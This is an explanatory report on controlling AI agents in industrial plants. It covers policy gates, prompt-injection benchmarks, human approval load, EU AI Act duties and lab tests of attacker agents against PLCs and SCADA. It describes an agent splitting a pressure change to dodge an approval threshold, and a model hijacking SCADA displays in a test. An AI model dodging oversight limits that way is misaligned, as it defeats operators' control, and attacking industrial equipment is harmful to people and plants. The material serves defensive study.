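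Finally, the operator needs records and a way to revoke access. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions after it behaves unexpectedly. In a plant, the operator must also decide what happens to work left unfinished when an agent loses access. If the gate blocks an agent halfway through a pressure change, conventional software has to hold the current pressure, return to the old one or complete the change.

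### Raising a set point from 60 to 68 bar

Suppose an agent at a compressor station submits a structured request at 14:00 to raise the discharge pressure from 60 to 68 bar. The request contains the asset, operation, new value and speed of change. The limits below are hypothetical.

| Test | Rule | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Station A's discharge pressure only | Station A's discharge pressure | Pass |
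| Operation | Set points, but no alarm or shutdown limits | Change a set point | Pass |
| Range | 55 to 70 bar | 68 bar | Pass |
| Rate of change | At most 0.5 bar a minute | 8 bar over 16 minutes | Pass |
| Time window | Start and finish between 14:00 and 14:30 | Could finish at 14:16 | Pass |
| Approval | A named gas controller approves any change above 5 bar | No approval yet | Hold |

The gate holds the request and shows it to the gas controller. If she approves it at 14:10, the gate repeats the other tests, because conditions may have changed in the meantime. The pressure would reach 68 bar at 14:26, so the change can go ahead. If she approves it at 14:20, the change would not finish until 14:36, so the gate rejects it. Her approval covers only this station, value and speed, so the agent cannot reuse it to request 69 bar.

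A request for 72 bar would fail the range test without taking any of the controller's time. A request to jump straight to 68 bar would fail the rate test, and the gate would return the reason so the agent could submit a slower change.

Under these rules, the agent could still make an 8 bar change without approval by splitting it into two requests of 4 bar, each below the approval threshold. The gate needs to add up recent changes so that the second request requires approval.

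In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) describe a similar gate on working equipment, a PLC-controlled test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air. Every command from their agents passes through the same software, which checks whether the agent may change the set point, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. The software then applies limits to the size of each step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time between changes. Finally, it writes the value, reads it back and records the command.

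The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. This shows that an agent can do useful control work within such limits, but 14 runs at one plant are too few to establish reliability. The success rate also does not measure how well the gate would resist an attacker.

Checking the command alone is not enough, because whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the machine. If technicians have isolated a relief valve for maintenance, a pressure of 68 bar may be unsafe even though it is within the permitted range. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested this with 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair used the same command, but the machine's state made it allowed in one and forbidden in the other. For example, a machine could run at 100 revolutions a minute when its safety light curtain was clear,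 but not when something had interrupted the beam.

Without the machine state, four language models answered both halves correctly in at most one of the 15 pairs. The two halves of a pair looked identical to the model, so it could get both right only by luck. With the state, scores ranged from 0 to 13. A conventional program that applied the rules scored 15, but those rules had also determined the correct answers, so its score is not independent evidence of safety. The gate therefore needs live readings from the plant, and should get them from a source the agent cannot alter.

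Researchers have built similar gates for laboratory equipment. *APEXA* (2026) describes checks on position, speed and duration for motors at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Server code runs the checks before any motor command, and the team tested them on a simulated controller. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), the control application of a coating machine limits the agent but has no model of the coating process. Such a gate can protect the machine and still allow a command that ruins the product.

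A more restrictive design limits the agent to a fixed list of options. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), agents propose combinations of ten security measures for a network gateway. Conventional software then rejects combinations that conflict or need too much computing power, and makes the final choice. A hijacked agent could still influence that choice, but it could not add a measure that isn't on the list.

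### Attack success and lost task completion

Most measurements of policy gates come from office tasks. Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle bank payments, messages, travel bookings and office documents while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. It measures how often the attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agents complete.

In *NOMOS* (2026), Yu, Kim and Choi of the company Corners compared two gates on the banking tasks, using the same model for both. The first, Progent, uses a language model to write permission rules for each task, and conventional software enforces them. Their own system, also called NOMOS, turns a written company policy into fixed rules before the agent starts. One rule allows payments only to recipients the user named or had dealt with before.

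Palumbo and colleagues built a gate called FORGE that tracks which messages and documents may have influenced an action. They tested one set of rules that checks where each part of a command came from and a stricter set that blocks most consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted material.

| Gate and test | Attack success, without and with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with gate |
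|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, tested by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| FORGE, source-checking rules, tested by Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, stricter rules, tested by Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| Gateway in *aiAuthZ* | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

The three studies used different models and tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In the FORGE experiment, however, the stricter rules reduced attacks by only another 0.3 percentage points and almost halved the number of completed tasks. The NOMOS banking result is based on 16 legitimate tasks, too few to rule out chance as the cause of its 8.3-point loss.

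Much of the loss comes from tasks in which the agent must act on something it has read. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a bill when the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. To a gate, this looks like an attack that plants an account number in a document, so NOMOS blocks both. Yu and colleagues measured losses of up to 76 points on such tasks outside banking.

A plant agent that takes a target pressure from a work order presents the same difficulty. But a plant operator can list the valves and setpoints in advance, while a bank cannot list every future payee. The loss may therefore be smaller in a plant, but these experiments did not measure it.

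Poorly written rules can make a gate unusable. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from company policies, then checked them with conventional software. Without those checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers. A similar error in a plant could block the command that restores normal operation, so engineers need to test the gate as carefully as the agent.

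The two models tested in *aiAuthZ* (last row of the table), both from 2026, resisted every attack even without the gateway. Adding the gateway therefore did not improve measured security, and it reduced usefulness by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. If models continue to improve, operators may reasonably ask why they should accept less useful agents.

The test used only 20 task-attack pairs per condition and one standard attack, so it does not show how the models would respond to an attacker who adapts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers inserted the malicious command themselves to simulate a fully compromised model. Their enforcement layer still let 18 attacks succeed across four sets of tasks. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), a gate cut the success rate of attempts to gain extra privileges from 99.5% to zero. *Separation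 of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, partly because of a sandbox, but the system wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions even after reviewers had corrected individual cases.

Gates also catch mistakes when there is no attack. Yu and colleagues tested an airline customer-service agent and found that, without a gate, 66.3% of its changes to bookings and other records broke company policy, often because it made them without asking the customer to confirm. With the gate, 2.6% did. The agent made a third as many changes, but its success rate did not fall. For a plant, these results are a stronger argument for a gate than the attack figures, since a model well defended against attacks can still get its task wrong.

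The delay from enforcement checks matters little for most agent decisions. FORGE's checks took less than a millisecond at the median, and the gate in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* took about 40 milliseconds. Either delay is insignificant for a pressure change that takes 16 minutes.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that fixed yes-or-no permissions are the wrong approach because they cannot account for relationships, intentions and context. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst request the same financial report, and the agent gives the analyst a version without confidential figures. They propose a separate reasoning system to make such decisions, but their paper contains no experiment. Their argument is persuasive for sharing information, where a partial answer can be useful, but much weaker for a valve command,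 which needs limits that engineers can state and test in advance.

Commercial agents often lack enforced limits of this kind. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that the commercial agents it examined relied largely on approval from the user or an AI reviewer. AI reviewers can fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some attempts to exceed the agent's authority when instructions were ambiguous.

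### The workload and reliability of human approval

Suppose an agent sends 200 requests during a 12-hour shift and a controller spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes 100 minutes, or 14% of the shift, and interrupts the controller every 3.6 minutes on average. Thirty seconds is enough to read a request, but probably not to check other instruments or ask a colleague. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 10 hours.

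The average also understates the workload in the busiest periods. If a fault produces 30 requests in 10 minutes, the controller needs 15 minutes to review them at 30 seconds each, even if she does nothing else.

At this volume, even a modest error rate lets harmful commands through. If one of the 200 requests in each shift is harmful and the controller misses one harmful request in ten, a harmful command gets through every ten shifts on average, or every five days in a control room with two shifts a day.

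People also become less careful when they approve requests all day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and computer files. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

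This is evidence of routine approval among software users. Automation bias is a related problem, in which a person accepts a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. A tired controller might approve a request without reading it, while a controller with automation bias might read it, see that a pressure gauge contradicts it and trust the agent anyway. The software studies do not show how often either happens in control rooms, where staff have different training and responsibilities. An operator could find out by putting faulty requests into a training simulator and counting how many its controllers catch.

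Approval works better when the gate removes most requests first. If fixed rules settle 180 of the 200 requests, the controller can spend three minutes on each of the remaining 20, six times as long as before, and still finish sooner, in an hour. The operator must then let the agent act within fixed limits on routine matters, the fifth of the six levels of authority, so that approval at the fourth level remains meaningful for larger changes.

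The information on the approval screen also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a prompt that says only "Allow this action?" leaves users guessing. One approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an experiment with 80 reviewers, shows the request's details, the relevant policy, related earlier actions and their combined consequence. For the pressure change, a similar screen could show the current pressure, recent changes, the state of the relief valves and the pressure the station would reach.

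The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by classifying its own request as routine.

### The cost of restricting agents to low-risk tasks

Critics can object that few tasks in a plant are both low-risk and non-sensitive, so limiting agents to them, as the agencies advise, would exclude most of their valuable uses. Read literally, the advice might prevent an agent from reading network diagrams, which CISA considers sensitive. It also fits awkwardly with the agencies' recommendation of temporary credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would never take.

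The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures, and they link their caution to the present immaturity of security practices and standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's NCSC similarly tells organisations to start with small, tightly bounded pilots. According to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, the agencies also point out that an organisation may be able to automate a repetitive task without an agent, or stop doing the task.

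Current evidence supports introducing AI agents cautiously. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It reports comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or run a system continuously. Computer networks are easier to test and restore than most industrial processes, so the evidence for agents in industrial plants is unlikely to be better.

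The lost benefit depends on the job. An agent can forecast maintenance, summarise alarms or draft a procedure without write access, provided the operator protects the data. Continuous optimisation and rapid fault recovery lose much more, because waiting for a person may remove the advantage of using an agent.

Risk also depends on the limits around a task. Changing a pressure by 1 bar within a tested range, with working relief valves and automatic reversal, is less dangerous than giving the same agent unrestricted access to the station. An operator could reasonably treat the small change as low-risk after testing the gate and the agent together. Treating recovery from a major fault as low-risk would be much harder to justify, because the live readings may be wrong, the usual limits may no longer apply, and the gate may block a necessary command or allow a harmful one.

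## European Union rules for AI safety components in infrastructure

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some of the same precautions legally binding. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the harm they could do. It permits "high-risk" systems but imposes requirements on their providers (those who develop them or put them on the market under their own name) and their deployers (the organisations that use them). Point 2 of Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure such as data centres, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water.

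### When AI counts as a safety component

*Recital 55*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, defines safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count.

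In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test also covers systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

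The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. Under the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it detects dangerous situations, detects urgent maintenance needs, prevents harm, limits harm, mitigates the consequences of harm, or supervises another safety system. An independent backup that would prevent the harm counts against classifying the system as high-risk.

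The draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity", meaning that a member state has designated it under a separate directive on resilience. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the same AI system falls outside this category when an undesignated company uses it.

The Commission's help site gives examples on both sides of the line in AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*.

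| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts, warnings of coming outages |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights, spotting heavy loads on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing signals |
| Water | Pressure sensing, predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
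| Gas | No example given | Pipeline maintenance forecasts, where separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Data centres | Fire alarm control | Predicting network load |

The Commission's examples do not follow one principle. It classes the bridge system as a safety component partly because the bridge can operate without it, like an emergency button, but excludes a road maintenance tool partly for the same reason. Grid anomaly detection is among both the included and the excluded examples, and the only visible difference is how directly the output relates to critical decisions.

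The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a purpose listed in Annex III is high-risk, so an operator cannot avoid the duties by adding a human approval step. But the Commission excludes the outage-warning system partly because that system only informs a control-room operator, who then decides what to do.

### A forecasting agent and a breaker agent

Suppose an electricity distributor that is a critical entity has two agents. The first forecasts the next day's demand and cannot send commands. It falls outside the high-risk category because other equipment performs the safety functions. The Commission even excludes grid-imbalance forecasts that could mislead traders and affect the grid's stability, because it considers the link to physical harm indirect.

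The second agent can open circuit breakers, the switches that interrupt current. If its purpose is to disconnect load before a transformer overheats, it is a safety component under every version of the test because it directly prevents physical damage.

A breaker agent that reroutes power to reduce losses is harder to classify. Its purpose is optimisation, which the draft guidelines exclude. But opening the wrong breaker could overload another line or cut off a hospital, and under the amended Act a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose. If the grid comes to depend on the agent for normal switching, the recital complicates the classification further, because it describes safety components as systems the infrastructure can function without. The Act outranks the guidelines, so the distributor would be wise to treat this agent as high-risk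 unless it can show that independent protection would prevent the harm.

Dividing the work between a forecasting agent and an agent that opens breakers would not avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the forecaster's output determines which breakers the other agent opens, the Commission treats the linked agents as one system. The Act exempts narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but a specific recommendation to open a breaker is neither.

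The legal test therefore does not follow the six levels of authority, since a system that only reads and advises can be high-risk and an optimiser that writes set points within fixed limits may not be.

### What the Act would require of the breaker agent

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to keep reviewing them for as long as the agent is in use. The provider must also test the agent against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. For example, it might set a maximum rate of wrong switching decisions and test separately with faulty sensor readings.

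Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically, but the Act does not list what the log must contain for infrastructure. A useful record would include the readings the agent received, the command it requested, the policy gate's decision, any human approval and the breaker's response. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short to reconstruct an intrusion if the attacker studied the network for longer.

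Under Article 14, the provider must design the agent so that human overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions the risk of automation bias.

Cutting this agent's power is not enough to stop it safely. If it has opened two of the three breakers in a switching sequence, halting there could overload one line. Disconnecting every customer would not be safe for the grid either, so conventional software has to take over, as it would with a half-finished pressure change.

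Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight that suits the risk, the context and the agent's autonomy. It does not require a person to approve each command, so an agent acting within fixed limits could comply. But a dispatcher cannot interrupt a breaker command that takes effect in a tenth of a second, so control over such fast actions depends on limits set beforehand, which the Act does not prescribe.

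Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the agent's accuracy in its instructions and make it resilient to faults, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans. It must also protect the agent against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Prompt injection fits the last description, though the article does not name it.

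Article 26 requires the distributor, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene. If the distributor has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A control room with too few staff to watch the agent would not meet the monitoring and oversight requirements, even if it had a working stop button.

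The distributor also takes on the provider's duties if it gives a general-purpose AI product control of breakers for a high-risk purpose, because it then becomes the provider of the resulting system. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, but the Omnibus exempts a vendor that has clearly ruled out high-risk use. An operator should settle this before it builds anything, since it may otherwise have to prove the safety of a model it cannot inspect.

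Infrastructure providers assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before it goes into service. National authorities supervise them afterwards, even when one company makes both the AI model and the agent. In most other fields, the Commission's AI Office would be in charge in that case. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

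### Railways, aviation and military systems

Railway and aviation products follow another route. The AI Act Service Desk's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions: the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, an independent check that it meets the legal requirements.

Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly to rail and aviation systems with high-risk status. The Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules under the laws for those sectors, according to the provisions collected in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*. Those requirements include Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15, but not the deployer duties in Article 26. A signalling supplier therefore has to follow railway certification, and the practical effect of the AI Act depends on when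 the Commission revises the railway rules. The Omnibus gives no deadline for that revision.

The Omnibus moves machinery to a similar route, but with a deadline. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. An agent that controls only a base's military power supply would be exempt. A civilian utility's agent would still be covered if the base were one of the utility's customers, because the utility also serves other customers. The European Commission says that AI safety components in nuclear energy production also fall outside the infrastructure category, though AI in a nuclear station's electrical equipment may fall within it.

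### Later dates and unfinished rules

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including the breaker agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

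Industrial equipment can stay in service for 15 years, so an AI component installed in 2027 could still be exempt in 2042. The exemption is probably less useful for language-model agents because vendors often replace the underlying models. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change. A new model probably should count if it changes the agent's decisions, since tests of the old model would not be good evidence about the new one.

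The guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, when the consultation was due to close, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. The final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

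Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into technical specifications. A provider that follows them gets a legal presumption that its system complies. In July 2026, EU lawmakers still described these standards as delayed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new deadlines are fixed and do not depend on publication of the standards.

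### What NIS2 requires now

Operators already have cybersecurity duties under NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, though several missed the deadline. The directive covers most medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport and other listed sectors. These include oil and hydrogen companies, which the AI Act's infrastructure category leaves out.

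NIS2 requires measures proportionate to the risk, such as access control, an asset inventory, backups, supply-chain security, incident handling and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

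The NIS2 duties cover an AI agent's account, its vendor and its connections to the plant, whether or not the agent is a safety component. If a hijacked agent shut down a compressor station, the operator would probably have to report it. But NIS2 does not specifically require an AI agent to have a stop function, a tested error rate or a person who can override it, so an operator could secure an agent's credentials well and still let it make poor decisions.

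### Too heavy, too late or too narrow

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They cited complexity and legal uncertainty, and the Omnibus partly supports their case by stating that the compliance burden is heavier than expected. A company that designs a system before the standards exist may have to redesign it later. The duties could also discourage useful protection, since an AI fire alarm requires more paperwork than an AI tool for cutting energy costs.

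The Act's duties are easier to defend for an agent that can open circuit breakers, since a careful operator would need logging, testing, fallback control and trained supervisors anyway. The Act mostly adds documentation and liability, and its narrow definition of a safety component excludes most industrial AI. Uncertainty about who is covered seems a stronger objection than the content of the duties.

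Those who think the law comes too late can point to the SANS survey, in which some AI deployments could already write to control systems. For systems in the EU, the high-risk duties are more than a year away, and identical copies of older products may never have to meet them.

The gaps in coverage will remain after the delay ends. If the Commission's narrow reading prevails, an optimisation agent may fall outside the category even with write access to OT. A cybersecurity agent is excluded even if it can disconnect a controller from the network. Small energy companies without critical-entity status are also excluded, although an attacker who hijacked the same agent at many of them could disturb the grid as much as by hijacking it at a large utility. The Commission could close part of the first gap by amending the guidelines to count an agent's permission to change physical equipment as evidence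 of what its failure could do. Closing the other two would require changes to the Act or to how member states designate critical entities.

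## Laboratory tests of AI agents against industrial equipment

How much an operator should spend on OT controls depends partly on what an attacker's AI agent can do to industrial equipment, because neither the AI Act nor permission limits restrain that agent. The Act binds the companies that supply and use AI, and permission limits bind the agents that an operator has let into its systems. Researchers have started to measure what attackers' agents can do, using testbeds and simulations because an experiment on a running plant could injure someone.

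### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, published the most widely reported test on 6 October 2026. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a factory with equipment from several manufacturers. Its network had office, intermediate and production zones and contained PLCs, operator screens, a SCADA platform, a motor with its drive, and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports hundreds of connected devices.

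Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them. Its staff told the models where the network's boundaries lay and gave them general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or detailed OT guidance. The models had to wait for a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

The models met all eight objectives. The fastest reported run took a little over 16 minutes from the breach of the perimeter to the model's first action in the control zone. In another test, an agent found a robotic arm, gained administrator rights over it and moved it in a controlled way within minutes.

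In the SCADA test, a model first altered a version of the operator screen that the control room was not using. It worked out why nothing had changed, corrected the mistake and took over the displays. It also found that a single SCADA gateway had live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. Anyone controlling that gateway could have sent commands to the PLCs while showing operators false readings. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that the model only inferred this possibility and that the test did not show falsified readings deceiving a real operator.

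The models achieved all eight objectives under conditions the firm chose, which shows that each was possible but gives little indication of how often an attack would work if repeated. The approval rule makes the result harder to interpret. If the staff rejected unpromising or dangerous steps, they gave the models expert help that a novice attacker could not. If they approved everything, waiting for approval only slowed the models down, and an unsupervised agent might need less than 16 minutes.

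Booz Allen calls the findings preliminary and says the consequences in a real plant would depend on its design, its mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access. The physical effects in the laboratory were controlled movements, and moving a robotic arm within its limits is much easier than wrecking a machine whose independent safety system is working.

The firm also has a commercial interest in AI attacks. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, it launched a product on the same day as a separate report on such attacks, and the product lures attackers' agents towards decoys. That does not make the factory results false, but it is a reason to want an independent repetition. Nobody can repeat the test exactly without knowing which models were used.

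Anyone repeating the factory test would need to know what software surrounded the two models, as well as the models' names. In the separate report, Booz Allen tested 18 models against an office network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a model ranked 15th matched Mythos once the firm added specialised attack software.

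### From a reachable controller to lasting physical harm

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that can already reach a PLC over the network can turn that access into sustained physical harm. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes, so that each controller read simulated sensors and drove simulated equipment. They gave the agent the controller's address, the type of process and the harmful goal, and let it see some of the process readings. The agent had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered.

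The team divided an attack into six stages:

1. The agent finds the controller's service.
2. It reads valid data.
3. It writes any value at all.
4. It writes a value that the control loop uses.
5. It keeps the process beyond a warning condition for a time.
6. It sustains the full harmful condition for longer.

Conventional software assigned the stages from network records and an independent trace of the process, without relying on an agent's own claim of success. This measure is stricter than those in most security tests, because a controller can accept a command that has no physical effect.

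Agents built on five families of language model made 240 attempts, averaging about half an hour each. In 75 of them (31.3%), the agent reached the last stage. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process.

The agents failed mainly at two points. In 98 of 240 attempts, they never obtained valid data from the controller. In 137 of the remaining 142, they went on to change a value that the control loop uses, but 62 of those 137 attempts did not produce the lasting effect the agent wanted. Zhou and colleagues explain that the control logic can overwrite a changed value, or the change may be too weak to hold the process in a harmful state.

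Better models will probably get past the first obstacle more often, because it consists largely of working out an unfamiliar interface. The second depends more on the plant. After changing a relevant value, agents with a richer view of the process reached their goal in 64.0% of attempts, compared with 44.2% for agents with a poorer view. An attacker who can see the effect of each change can correct the next one. An operator therefore has good reason to protect live process data, even on a historian or operator screens that cannot send commands.

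A 31% success rate would also be more serious if the attacker could keep trying. If attempts were independent, five would give about an 85% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because some combinations of model and controller are likely to be harder than others, and an attacker who fails once is more likely to be facing a hard one. In a plant, failed attempts may also alert staff, but only if somebody is watching for them.

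PLCBench leaves out the break-in, so it does not test how well segmentation works. Its processes are simplified, and there are no control-room staff who could intervene. However, the rules may have made the agents' task harder than a real attack, because they barred the agents from managing the controllers, for example by replacing their programs, which a real attacker might try. The 31% applies to one stage of an attack under these conditions and is not an estimate of the risk to a plant.

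### Simulated networks and attack plans

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them on longer attacks against simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to complete it, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet done so. Claude Mythos then became the first to complete it, succeeding in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which describes the institute's update of 13 May 2026. Tech Jack Solutions marks its figures as provisional because it had not checked them against the institute's own publication.

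Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the step from no completions to several is more informative than the rate. The industrial range also seems harder than the institute's 32-step simulation of an office network, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos reportedly in six. Unfamiliarity has been part of OT's protection, and these results suggest that it still helps, though less than it did. Since the first completion came so soon after a round with none, a figure from May is a poor guide to the newest models.

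Frenos, another security company, gave ten unnamed models information about industrial systems and asked them for attack plans in almost 17,000 tests. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* gives a much lower rate of full success for the three strongest models, 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos acknowledges that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study does not show them choosing targets or attacking without human direction.

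Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse, with the best reaching 36.2%. That gap gives operators some protection, because an AI company can close the account of a customer who plans attacks, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. However, Booz Allen's 15th-ranked model caught up with the leader through better software alone, so operators should not count on the gap lasting.

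### An attempted intrusion at a Mexican water utility

In May 2026 Dragos, the OT security company that Lee runs, described a real intrusion it had analysed with the firm Gambit Security. The attackers targeted several Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks and to write and refine their tools, one of which was 17,000 lines long.

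Inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a SCADA and industrial gateway platform as a potentially critical target and looked for a route to it. The attempt to enter the OT network failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any operational system.

The case is consistent with the laboratory results on what AI contributes to an attack. The models produced no new way of attacking industrial systems, but they reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed. Obscurity used to protect small utilities from people who knew little about water treatment, but such a person could use the model to identify which of many machines was worth attacking.

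Unlike in Booz Allen's study, the attackers in this intrusion did not reach the control systems. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. An attack can fail because the network is well segmented, a password is strong or the attacker has easier targets elsewhere, and the failure alone does not show which of these mattered. Dragos also has a commercial interest in the story. It uses the intrusion in its own *frontier ai in ot defense*, which announces an era of AI-accelerated attacks on OT.

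There is little other evidence from the field. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cites CISA warnings that attackers aim AI-generated scripts at industrial controllers and exploit internet-exposed devices and outdated software. Attackers have recently disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant, but Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. Attackers can evidently do serious damage without AI, which strengthens the case for basic controls regardless of the laboratory tests.

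### Which defences slowed the models

Booz Allen's study is the only one of these tests with published results on particular defences. The outcomes below come from InfoCom and Help Net Security's accounts, and the drawbacks are inferred from how each control works.

| Control | What happened in the tests | Cost to the operator of tightening it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and segmentation | Slowed or blocked some actions, but the models often found another route | Staff must list, test and maintain every permitted connection |
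| Security software on computers | Slowed the models or flagged unusual activity | It may need the vendor's approval or a cloud connection |
| Local-control setting on a motor | Blocked a remote start in one run | Somebody may have to travel to the machine |
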